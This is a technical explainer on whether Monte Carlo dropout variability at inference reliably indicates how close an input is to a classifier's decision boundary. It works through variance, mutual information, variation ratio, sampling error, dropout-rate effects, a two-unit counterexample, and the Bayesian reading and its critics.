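# Dropout variability at inference time as a measure of closeness to a decision boundary

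## Decision boundaries, dropout and the idea that connects them

A neural network that classifies inputs normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. When dropout is on, it sets randomly selected units of the network to zero, so two runs on one image can produce different class probabilities and sometimes different classes. Researchers have used the size of these differences as a sign that an input lies near the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The method appeals largely because it avoids searching for the boundary directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. A network trained with dropout only has to be run again on the same input. Whether the inference holds depends on what "near" means and on whether one infers closeness from variability or variability from closeness.

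### From an input to a predicted class

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one score per class. These scores, called logits, can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 2, 1 and −1. The softmax then gives 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, and the predicted class is "cat", which has the largest logit and therefore the largest probability. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into the probability of one class, and the other class gets the remainder.

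Raising the "dog" logit to 2 makes "cat" and "dog" tie at 48.8% each, and any further rise makes the prediction "dog". An input that produces such a tie lies on the decision boundary, which *IPGuard* (2019) defines as the set of inputs for which at least two classes share the largest probability. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines a boundary for each pair of classes as the set of inputs where their two logits are equal. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) also requires that no other class score higher. This excludes ties between the second and third classes, which can be crossed without changing the prediction. In the two-class case, the boundary is where z equals 0 and both probabilities are 50%.

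The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. This distance depends on how length is measured, usually as the Euclidean length over all pixels or as the largest change to any single pixel. Computing the exact minimum is infeasible for deep networks, so Mickisch and colleagues search for a short change that flips the prediction and use its length as the estimate. The estimate cannot be too small, but it can be too large because a shorter change may exist.

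### Dropout in training and afterwards

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a large network fits its training examples well but new examples badly. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, traced the problem to units whose features help only alongside several specific other units. They omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 on each pass of a training example, so that a unit had to be useful in many different combinations. They tested the method mainly on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best earlier result for a standard network, without extra tricks, was 160 errors. Dropout with a cap on the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

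The dropout rate is the probability of setting a unit to zero, and the dropout mask is the random pattern of zeroed units in one run. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) calls the network left by each mask a "thinned" network, and all the thinned networks share one set of weights. Training with dropout therefore trains a very large number of networks at once, though it samples any one of them rarely or never.

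Once training ends, practitioners normally switch dropout off, so the network gives the same prediction each time it runs on the same input. Ideally they would average the predictions of all 2ⁿ thinned networks, but there are too many to run. Srivastava and colleagues approximate the average with one run of the full network, after multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by the probability of keeping that unit. At a dropout rate of 0.5, twice as many units are active as in training, so halving the weights keeps the expected input to the next layer unchanged. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) point out in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that scaling up the surviving outputs during training has the same effect. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the halved weights reproduce the geometric mean of all the thinned networks' predictions exactly. In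 deeper networks the match is approximate, but Hinton and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as averaging over many dropout networks.

Leaving dropout on at inference deliberately makes the output vary between runs. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed what is now called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the trained network many times on one input, with a new random mask each time, and records the average and spread of the outputs. They justified the method by interpreting the masks in Bayesian terms. The learned weights stay fixed, but the set of active units varies, so each run is in effect a slightly different classifier with its own decision boundary.

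### Why variability might reveal closeness

If dropping units in a two-class network shifts the logit by up to 0.5 in either direction for every input, an input with a logit of 0.1 gets probabilities between 40% and 65%, and its predicted class flips from run to run. An input with a logit of 4 stays between 97% and 99%. Each dropout mask moves the decision boundary slightly, which changes the predicted class of inputs close to the boundary but not of distant ones.

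*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) similarly likens the class probabilities to distances between the input and the class boundaries. It likens the dropout variance (the variance of a class probability across masks, for one fixed input) to the variance of those distances, which arises because the boundaries' true location is uncertain. Taken literally, this comparison has a problem, because the variance describes how much a boundary moves, which is separate from how far it is from the input. An input can be far from a boundary that moves a great deal, or close to one that hardly moves. The words "whatever the input" in the toy example obscure this problem.

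The same reasoning works without dropout. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) alters a trained network slightly, for example by changing the activation of randomly selected neurons, and counts how often an input's label changes. It keeps only altered networks with at least 90% of the original accuracy, so that the boundary does not move too far. Images manipulated to cause errors changed label markedly more often than normal images, as would be expected if such images usually lie just across a boundary.

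In an early illustration using dropout itself, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran a small image classifier 100 times on each of 12 versions. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. For the upright digit, the range of scores for class 1 was well separated from those for the other classes. In the middle of the series, the ranges overlapped and the probabilities could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Variability was therefore high around the point where the predicted class changed, as expected if it reflects closeness to a decision boundary. But a digit lying halfway on its side is also unlike anything in the training set, and nobody measured its distance to the boundary, so the high variability could be due to closeness to the boundary, the unfamiliar input or both.

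### Three meanings of "borderline"

People call an input borderline in at least three senses: its boundary distance is small, its two highest class probabilities are nearly equal, or a person looking at it cannot settle on a label. These senses are easy to confuse. For example, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses "boundary distance" for a quantity computed from the class scores, which is closer to the second sense than to the first. It separately uses human assessors to judge whether the generated images show features of both classes.

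The top-two gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities. It is measured in the network's output, while boundary distance is measured in the input space. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) draws this distinction explicitly for logits. Near an input, the boundary distance is roughly the difference between the top two logits divided by the slope, which is how fast that difference can change per unit of distance. In a two-class network, for example, a logit of 5 means a probability of 99.3%, but if the logit can fall by 20 per unit of distance, the boundary is only about 0.25 units away. A logit of 0.5 means a probability of only 62%, but with a slope of 0.1 the boundary is about 5 units away.

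A photograph can be clear to a person even when its boundary distance and top-two gap are both zero. Paiton and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as ships and horses. Changes of Euclidean length 0.25, each in the most damaging direction their search could find, reduced a conventionally trained network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The changes are not visually noticeable. If such a change is applied gradually to a clear picture of a horse, two classes tie at some point before the label flips. Both measures are zero at that point, but a person still sees a horse. The measures can also disagree with each other on the original photograph,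 whose boundary distance is tiny even if the network gives "horse" a probability near 100%, which makes the top-two gap large.

Handwritten digits are a weaker example because the change is much easier to see. On MNIST, the same search needed a change of length 2, or about 0.07 per pixel, to bring accuracy down to a similar level. The length at which a picture becomes ambiguous to people also varies. For a network trained to resist such manipulation, Paiton and colleagues show a ship that might pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, and a horse that is still plainly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

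A classifier may also be confident about an input that people find ambiguous. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) shows a generated digit that could be a 4 or a 9. A person may be unable to choose, but the softmax function doesn't force a classifier to give the two labels similar probabilities.

If nearly all ordinary photographs lie within a short distance of the boundary, calling an input "near the boundary" in absolute terms barely distinguishes it from the others. Every test of the idea should therefore compare inputs to the same network and check whether those with higher dropout variability tend to be closer to the boundary.

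### Two claims in one

Kang and colleagues reasoned that images close to the decision boundary should vary more when different neurons drop out. They then took the greater variation of their own images as an indication that those images were close to the boundary. That inference relies on the converse claim, that inputs which vary more are near the boundary. Neither claim implies the other, just as measles causes fever but most fevers are not measles. Catching every borderline input requires the first claim, while calling an input borderline because its runs disagree requires the converse.

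An input can lie exactly on the decision boundary and still show no variation under dropout. Suppose a two-class network's logit is a weighted sum of its hidden units' outputs, with no constant term, and all those outputs are zero for some input. The logit is then 0 and the probability 50%, which puts the input on the boundary. Dropout only sets to zero outputs that are already zero, so every run returns 50%. Less contrived cases arise when dropout disturbs a prediction too little to flip it. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns networks that label images pixel by pixel, describes a pixel with a probability near 5%, for which 30 runs might all fall between 3% and 8%. If a tiny change to the image would nonetheless flip that pixel's label, the runs would not reveal it. Mickisch and colleagues stress that the boundary tends to be close to natural images in only a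 few directions, and that random noise seldom changes the prediction. Dropout masks are also random, and there is no obvious reason why one should have the same effect as the specific small change that flips the label.

The converse fails because an input's predictions can vary strongly under dropout even when the input lies far from the boundary. In a two-class ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by ten also multiplies its distance to the boundary and its logit under every mask by ten. The sign of each logit stays the same, so the same masks flip the prediction. If a third of the masks flipped it at the original point, a third still do so ten times farther out. The probabilities are now closer to 0% and 100%, so they vary more between runs.

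Real networks do not always show the pattern expected from these constructions, and how often they do is an empirical question. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026), an accelerator physics study, states that uncertainty should ideally be high at the decision boundary, where classes overlap, and low inside well-separated classes. Monte Carlo dropout performed poorly by that standard in the study. The paper suggests that dropout was disabling important units, in which case the variability would depend more on the network's construction than on the input's position.

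Variability between runs has causes other than closeness to a decision boundary. According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the spread of Monte Carlo dropout mainly represents model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. This is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Plentiful training data on both sides of a boundary may fix its position firmly, and even inputs close to it then have little model uncertainty.

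An input is ambiguous if informed people would label it differently, or if its true label is random given the available observations. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more training data does not reduce it. For example, a digit drawn halfway between a 4 and a 9 remains ambiguous however many other digits the network is trained on. A network that has learned the ambiguity well may return nearly equal probabilities for the two labels in every dropout run, so ambiguous inputs are a natural place to look for predictions that lie on the boundary but vary little between runs.

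The converse claim is less secure for inputs unlike the training data. Training does little to constrain the network's behaviour on such inputs, so the runs may disagree regardless of where the boundary is, or they may agree. In *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that places probabilities on whole functions, rose inside a gap in the training data. The dropout network's variance stayed constant across the gap, although its errors there were large.

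## How the variability is computed

Judging one input by Monte Carlo dropout takes five steps:

1. Put the network in test mode, then switch only its dropout layers back on.
2. Run the input through the network T times, with a new random mask each time.
3. Record the class probabilities from each run.
4. Reduce the T sets of probabilities to one number that measures how much they differ.
5. Compare that number with a threshold, and treat an input above it as near the decision boundary.

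The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel on a batch of T copies of the input.

### Switching on dropout alone

Some other layers also behave differently in training, especially batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to mean 0 and variance 1. According to *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (2018), this layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples during training, and fixed stored averages afterwards. If it stayed in training mode, an image's probabilities would depend on which other images were in its batch, and the measured spread would reflect both this dependence and the dropout masks. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a separate method that uses this batch randomness deliberately.

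In PyTorch, torchbayesian's *enable_mc_dropout* function sets the dropout layers to training mode and leaves all other layers as they are. According to *Dropout at test time in densenet*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, putting the whole network in training mode would also overwrite the stored averages. One contributor adds that this kind of switch doesn't affect dropout written as a function call instead of a layer. In that case, dropout stays off and every run returns the same probabilities, which could be mistaken for a very stable prediction.

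### Five statistics

Let p(c,t) be the probability of class c in run t, and m(c) its average over the T runs. In the table below, Σ is a sum over classes and "avg" is an average over runs. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it peaks at 1 bit when each has 50%. The last two columns show results for two inputs to a two-class network. The network gives the first class a probability of 0.5 in every run for input X, and 0.05 in half the runs and 0.95 in the other half for input Y.

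| Statistic | Formula | Input X | Input Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance of class c, v(c) | avg of (p(c,t) − m(c))² | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Standard deviation summed over classes | Σ √v(c) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Variation ratio | 1 − f/T, where f is the number of runs that predict the most common class | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | entropy of the averages m(c) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | predictive entropy − avg of the single runs' entropies | 0 | 0.71 bits |

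Each run of Y lies 0.45 from the average, so the variance is 0.45², or 0.2025. A single run with probabilities of 5% and 95% has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Subtracting this from the average prediction's entropy of 1 bit gives 0.71 bits of mutual information. The variation ratio for X assumes that the software breaks every tie the same way.

Both inputs have an average prediction of 50%, so both have a top-two gap of 0 and the highest possible predictive entropy. X lies exactly on the decision boundary under every mask, like the earlier input whose hidden units all output zero. Y lies well to one side of it under half the masks and well to the other side under the rest. Predictive entropy is high for both inputs because their average is 50%, and it would be the same if the predictions didn't vary between masks.

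The name "variation ratio" refers to two quantities. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) counts the runs that don't predict the most common class, as in the table. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, subtract the largest averaged probability from 1. If every run gives the same class 60%, the count yields 0 and the other formula yields 0.4, even though the runs are identical. The counted version most closely matches the picture of a moving boundary, because in a two-class network it estimates how often a random mask puts the input on the less common side. It ignores how far the probabilities move, so an input whose probability for one class ranges from 51% to 99% scores 0.

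The averages m(c) also define a classifier, and its boundary may differ from that of the network run once with dropout off. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes one image network whose averaged predictions were less accurate than its single run without dropout, so the two must have disagreed on some images. Anyone who claims that an input is near "the" boundary therefore has to specify which classifier's boundary they mean.

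### Why variance and mutual information move together

Smith and Gal gave a mathematical reason to expect the two to agree. With natural logarithms, mutual information is

Σ [avg of p(c,t) ln p(c,t) − m(c) ln m(c)].

They replaced each ln p with p − 1, the start of its Taylor series around p = 1. The terms that are linear in p cancel, because the runs average to m(c), and the rest is

Σ [avg of p(c,t)² − m(c)²] = Σ v(c).

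The leading term of the mutual information is therefore the sum of the dropout variances. Smith and Gal offered this as a reason why variance, which they considered ad hoc, had worked in earlier studies of manipulated images. However, the approximation ln p ≈ p − 1 is accurate only when p is close to 1. At p = 0.05, p − 1 is −0.95, while ln p is about −3.0.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy itself around the averages. The curve −p ln p bends downwards, and it bends more sharply where p is small. Runs that scatter around an average therefore have a lower entropy, on average, than the average itself. To second order the shortfall is

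mutual information ≈ Σ v(c) / (2 m(c)),

in natural units, or nats, of 1.44 bits each. For Y both averages are 0.5, so both approximations give 0.405 nats, or 0.58 bits, against the exact 0.71. They separate when the average is lopsided. If a probability alternates between 3% and 7%, the exact mutual information is 0.0043 nats. The second-order formula gives 0.0042, and the plain sum of variances gives 0.0008.

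With two classes, the second-order formula becomes v / (2m(1 − m)). Two inputs with the same average m therefore rank the same way on either measure, at least while the spread is small. Inputs with different averages may rank differently, because a given variance v counts for more when m is near 0 or 1.

Toure and Stephens point out that the variance also can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the average probability across runs. This limit is 0.25 at an average of 50% but only 0.0099 at an average of 1%. A variance of 0.2 is possible only if the average lies between 28% and 72%. To that extent, a high dropout variance implies a small gap between the top two averaged probabilities in any network, but the limit implies nothing about distance to the boundary.

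Toure and Stephens show when their approximation fails by comparing it with the next term of the expansion, which depends on how skewed the runs are. They advise caution when the ratio of the two exceeds 0.3. This check detects only skewed runs. Y's runs are symmetrical, so it passes with a ratio of 0 even though the approximation is 18% too low.

The choice of statistic can matter more in practice than these formulas suggest. Gal and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 labelled images, then repeatedly added the ten images that scored highest on a given statistic. To reduce the error to 5%, they needed 335 images with mutual information and 695 with standard deviation averaged over classes, which ranks inputs exactly as the sum does. Random selection needed 835. Selecting by 1 minus the largest averaged probability, which does not measure variability, needed the fewest images, 295.

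These are averages of three repetitions, and they concern which images are useful for training, not which are near a boundary. One possible reason for the gap is that taking square roots before summing gives more weight to small variations across many classes. An input with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of ten classes scores 1.0, above Y's 0.9, even though its variances add up to 0.1, compared with 0.405 for Y.

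### How many runs

The T masks are a tiny sample of those possible. Hasan, Khosravi and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation*, note that one layer of 100 units has more than 10²⁹ masks. The precision of the estimate depends on T and on how the outputs are distributed across masks, and hardly at all on the number of possible masks.

Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give the exact sampling variance of the estimated dropout variance:

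(1/T) × (μ₄ − μ₂² (T − 3)/(T − 1)).

Here μ₂ is the true dropout variance and μ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. The formula assumes that the variance estimate divides the sum of squared deviations by T − 1 instead of T, which removes a small downward bias. For normally distributed outputs, μ₄ equals 3μ₂², and the typical error as a share of the true variance is √(2/(T − 1)). That is 47% with 10 runs, 32% with 20, 14% with 100 and 4.5% with 1,000. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

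Class probabilities are often far from normally distributed. Y takes only two values, equally often, and ten runs estimate its variance to within about 15%. But if an input has a probability of 2% under most masks and 90% under one mask in fifty, ten runs miss the jump 82% of the time and give a variance of 0. Even with 100 runs, the typical error in the variance estimate is 69%. This makes such borderline inputs hard to find, because a few masks do move the boundary past the input, but a short series of runs will usually miss them.

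The number of runs varies widely between studies. Smith and Gal used 20, and Hasan and colleagues used 100. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compares methods on two-class networks, used 200 and found no significant change in its results with 50 or 500. That is plausible for results pooled over many inputs, because individual errors largely average out. Deciding whether one particular input is above a threshold generally takes more runs.

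### Dropout rate, layer placement and network size

More runs give a better estimate of the variance that the masks produce, but that variance depends on how someone built and trained the network. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the simplest case. Their network outputs the sum of K weights, drops each weight with probability d, and learns to output the average ȳ of its training data. For large K the variance of the output is approximately

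ȳ² d / (K(1 − d)).

With 500 weights and an average of 10, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.20. Doubling the number of weights halves the variance. Model uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates, but this variance does not, because the formula includes neither the number of training examples nor their scatter.

Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214 at the two rates, and 0.076 and 0.249 on more scattered data. They attributed the differences from the theory to sampling noise, but with a million runs per estimate, the sampling of masks can explain very little of the excess. Unequal weights are a likelier explanation, because the formula assumes that all the weights are equal, and unequal weights with the same sum would give a larger variance.

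A bias term, which is a learned constant added to a layer's output, can matter just as much. In a network with several layers, trained on data scattered around a constant, Verdoja and Kyrki found no dropout variance if the last layer had a bias term. Training had set the network's weights to zero, so the bias alone produced the output. Without the bias term, the variance reappeared and grew with the dropout rate.

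The variance in these experiments also grew with the size of the output. The networks predicted quantities rather than classes, but a logit is the same kind of output, so a large logit, far from the boundary value of 0, may vary more than a small one before the softmax compresses it. The effect was most visible with dropout just before the last linear layer, and Verdoja and Kyrki suggest confining dropout to the inner layers when outputs differ widely. Smith and Gal instead applied dropout only before the new final layer of a pretrained image network, so the image features are the same in every run and only their weighting varies. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) places dropout after every batch normalisation step, so the features vary too.

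*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, reports that larger networks need higher dropout rates and that, at a fixed size, lower rates reduce uncertainty. It also proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate falls to zero as the amount of training data grows without limit. Together with Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, this implies that more data will reduce the variability only if someone retunes the rate.

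Changing the dropout rate after training also has large effects. Luna, Luna and Figueiredo (2025), in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, trained a network at a rate of 0.5 to predict house values in areas of California, then ran it at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. The average standard deviation rose steadily with the rate, while the prediction error was lowest near the training rate, at about 0.4 to 0.6. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same rise in variance for two image classifiers.

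Changing the dropout rate can change which inputs look most variable, a more troublesome effect than a change of scale. In the California study, predictions for one area had a standard deviation of $24,600 at a rate of 0.1, and predictions for another had a standard deviation of $9,550. At a rate of 0.8, the figures were $73,700 and $120,000, so the order reversed. Sampling error is far too small to explain the reversal, because with 100 runs and normal outputs it is only about 7% of the standard deviation.

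*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a particle physics paper, tested a network trained at a dropout rate of 10% with inference rates from 5% to 95%. For a given average score, the uncertainty kept the same order of magnitude at all rates below 30%, and the paper concludes that the choice of rate does not matter. But the uncertainty can change severalfold and keep the same order of magnitude, which would be enough to move many inputs across a threshold.

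There is no agreed way to choose the dropout rate, and each layer may need its own (*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, 2025). The study of astronomical spectra tried a grid of values, found the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5%. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) avoided the need for a grid search by making the masks continuous, so that the network could learn the rate during training.

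*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) used three search algorithms to choose the dropout rate and layer sizes. On an artificial two-class problem, the best of the three cut the calibration error (the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy) from 7.2% to 3.4%, while accuracy stayed at 96.5%. On a noisier version of the problem, the same algorithm reduced the calibration error only from 9.5% to 8.2%. The training objective also penalises the entropy of every run, whether or not the prediction is right, which discourages intermediate probabilities even for inputs on the boundary. All these methods tune for accuracy, likelihood or calibration, and a network can do well on those without its dropout variance tracking distance to the boundary.

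### Setting the threshold

Because the scale of the variance depends on these settings, a threshold chosen for one network is of little use on another. In Verdoja and Kyrki's linear example, a threshold of 0.1 would flag every output at a dropout rate of 0.5 and none at 0.2, for the same data and task. One can avoid this problem of scale by scoring a set of ordinary inputs with the same network and flagging anything above, for example, the 95th percentile of those scores. But changing the dropout rate can also change the order of the variances, as it did for the two Californian areas, and a percentile cannot correct for that.

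A percentile threshold fixes how many inputs are flagged, but not whether they are the right ones. Hasan and colleagues judged thresholds on predictive entropy by the share of wrong predictions they flagged and the share of correct predictions they left unflagged. They varied the threshold at a fixed dropout rate, and the rate at a fixed threshold. These measures show how well a threshold catches mistakes, but not how well it finds inputs near the boundary, because a network can be confidently wrong far from its boundary and correct close to it. Setting a threshold for closeness would require measured boundary distances for a sample of inputs to the same network.

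## Mathematical analysis of when variability tracks distance

In a small two-class network, both the dropout variance and the distance to the boundary have simple formulas, so one can compare them directly. The variance depends on how far the masks move the logit and on how close the average logit is to zero, but only the closeness to zero is related to the boundary.

### Two formulas for variability

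For one input, let m be the average logit across dropout masks, s the logit's standard deviation across masks, and p the sigmoid of m. Over a short range the sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope p(1 − p). A mask that shifts the logit slightly therefore shifts the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, so

dropout variance ≈ (p(1 − p))² s².

The slope is 0.25 on the boundary, 0.105 at a logit of 2 and 0.018 at a logit of 4. If s is 0.5 for all three inputs, their variances are 0.0156, 0.0028 and 0.00008. So with s fixed, the variance falls as the logit moves away from zero. The formula is accurate only when s is small. For a normally distributed logit centred on 0, it overestimates the variance by 12% at s = 0.5 and 44% at s = 1.

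A mask flips the prediction when it pushes the logit past 0. If the logit is roughly normally distributed across masks, then

flip probability ≈ Φ(−|m|/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The result is 50% on the boundary, 16% when the average logit is one standard deviation from zero, and 2.3% at two. This is the quantity that the counted version of the variation ratio estimates.

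Away from the boundary, the variance and the flip probability both depend on s, so a distant input with a large s can have the same value as a closer input with a smaller s. For example, an input with a logit of 2 has the same dropout variance as an input on the boundary if the masks move its logit 2.4 times as much. The flip probability is more reliable on the boundary, where it is 50% for any s above zero, while the variance there can be arbitrarily small if s is small.

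### What determines the spread of the logit

Suppose that dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. Call the outputs of that layer's units the features h₁, h₂ and so on, their weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the dropout rate δ. The network divides the outputs of the units it keeps by 1 − δ. Feature j then contributes w_j h_j/(1 − δ) to the logit with probability 1 − δ, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is w_j h_j, with variance δ/(1 − δ) × (w_j h_j)². The masks treat the units independently, so the variances add up:

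s² = δ/(1 − δ) × Σ (w_j h_j)².

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives a penalty for logistic regression that is based on the same expression. The paper's formula for the variance itself has a stray factor of one half, which does not appear in the penalty.

The distance from the features to the boundary is |m|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This distance is measured in feature space and can differ greatly from the distance in pixel space, because a small change to an image may change the features a lot. With more than two classes, the same formulas apply to the difference between any two logits, with w as the difference between their weight vectors.

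Positive and negative contributions cancel in m, but s² adds their squares. An input can therefore have a small logit, and so be near the boundary, because it has strong evidence for both classes or because it has hardly any evidence for either. s is large only in the first case.

Writing D for the distance |m|/‖w‖, the ratio in the flip probability becomes

|m|/s = D / (a √(δ/(1 − δ))), with a² = Σ w_j² h_j² / Σ w_j².

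Here a is a weighted average of the sizes of the features. If every feature has the same magnitude in every input, a is constant and the flip probability falls steadily as the distance grows. At a dropout rate of 0.5 with features of ±1, the flip probability is Φ(−D). The dropout variance also falls steadily, because s is the same for all inputs. Units with a tanh activation, whose outputs saturate at −1 and 1, can come close to this condition. ReLU units can do so only trivially, because their outputs are never negative and equal magnitudes would therefore mean identical features for every input.

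When a differs between inputs, flip probability can fail to rank them by distance. If all the weights have the same magnitude, it ranks inputs by D/‖h‖, the distance relative to the length of the feature vector. Without a constant term, this ratio is the sine of the angle between the feature vector and the boundary. Multiplying an input by ten, as in the earlier ReLU example, therefore moves it farther from the boundary without making its prediction flip less often.

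Dropout in earlier layers adds another source of spread, because the features themselves then vary. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) separates the sources with the law of total variance. Applied here, the law gives

s² = δ/(1 − δ) × Σ w_j² × (average of h_j²) + variance of Σ w_j h_j,

where the average and the variance run over the masks of the earlier layers. The added variance depends on how those masks change the features, which has no fixed relation to the distance from the boundary either.

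### A counterexample with two units

This example uses two features with weights of 1 each, no constant term and a dropout rate of 0.5, so the values of kept features are doubled. The four possible masks are equally likely. The table below shows the logits for keeping both features, only the first, only the second, and neither.

| Features | Distance to boundary | Logits under the four masks | s | Dropout variance |
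|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, −2) | 0.71 | 2, 6, −4, 0 | 3.61 | 0.146 |
| B = (1, −0.5) | 0.35 | 1, 2, −1, 0 | 1.12 | 0.054 |
| C = (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

Ranking the three inputs by variance gives exactly the wrong order. A is the farthest from the boundary, but its output varies the most, while C lies on the boundary and its output hardly varies. A's two features have large, opposing effects on the output, so dropping one leaves nothing to offset the other. C's features have such small effects that dropping either makes little difference.

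Counting flips gives the same result for A and B, since for each point one mask in four reverses the prediction and another produces a tie. The normal approximation gives flip probabilities of 39% for A and 33% for B, again in the wrong order, but it correctly ranks C highest, at 50%. The variance formula fails for A, giving 0.50, which is twice the maximum possible variance of a probability.

The failure persists in a larger network, so it does not depend on the example having only two units, where one mask in four drops the whole layer. Replacing each feature with 100 copies of itself and dividing the weights by 100 leaves the average logits unchanged, shrinks s to a tenth, and increases the distances of A and B to 7.1 and 3.5, while C stays at 0. The variance formula, now fairly accurate, gives about 0.005 for A, 0.0007 for B and 0.00001 for C. The flip probabilities of A and B are 0.28%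 and 0.0004%, so A still ranks above B on both measures.

### The Bayesian reading of the spread

In these examples, s is just a by-product of the weights and features. Gal and Ghahramani proposed that it also measures model uncertainty. Their argument starts from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution before training is called the prior. Conditioning it on the training data gives the posterior, in which weights that fit the examples are more probable. The network predicts by averaging over the posterior. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a deep network, so variational inference approximates it with the member of a simpler family of distributions that is closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

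Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that imitates dropout, in which each unit's outgoing weights are randomly either kept at their learned values or set to zero. Finding the closest member then means minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the average misfit to the training data under random weights, and estimating it with one random draw per example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second is the divergence from the prior, which Gal and Ghahramani show is approximately a penalty on squared weights, the same as the weight decay many networks already use. With a suitable weight decay constant, this sum matches the objective for training a dropout network with weight decay.

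On this account, a network trained with dropout already contains an approximate posterior, and each run with a new mask is a sample from it. The network approximates a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of the Gaussian processes mentioned earlier. The result applies to any depth and activation function, provided that dropout precedes every layer of weights.

On this reading, uncertainty is distinct from closeness to the boundary. Gal and Ghahramani sketch a point far from the training data, to which the softmax of the average function gives a probability of 1. The plausible functions vary widely there, so averaging their softmax outputs gives a less confident prediction. Variability is therefore high at this point even though the average function is far from the boundary. Model uncertainty can also be low on the boundary itself when data are plentiful, so even a perfect Bayesian approximation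 would be an imperfect detector of borderline inputs.

### Osband's objection and the replies

Ian Osband challenged the Bayesian reading in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. According to *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023), Osband argued that Monte Carlo dropout estimates risk instead of uncertainty. Risk here means aleatoric uncertainty.

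Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) developed the objection into a proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of outputs across masks unchanged, whatever the loss, regulariser or architecture. This is because training minimises an average over examples, and copying every example does not change that average. They call this lemma "somewhat contrived", but it means the spread is the same whether the network is trained on one copy of a set of observations or a thousand.

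The paper's appendix corrects an error in the 2016 derivation and gives a more natural example, a linear network of the kind that Verdoja and Kyrki later analysed. Osband and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of this network's output is a fixed fraction of its mean. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, however many examples the network has seen.

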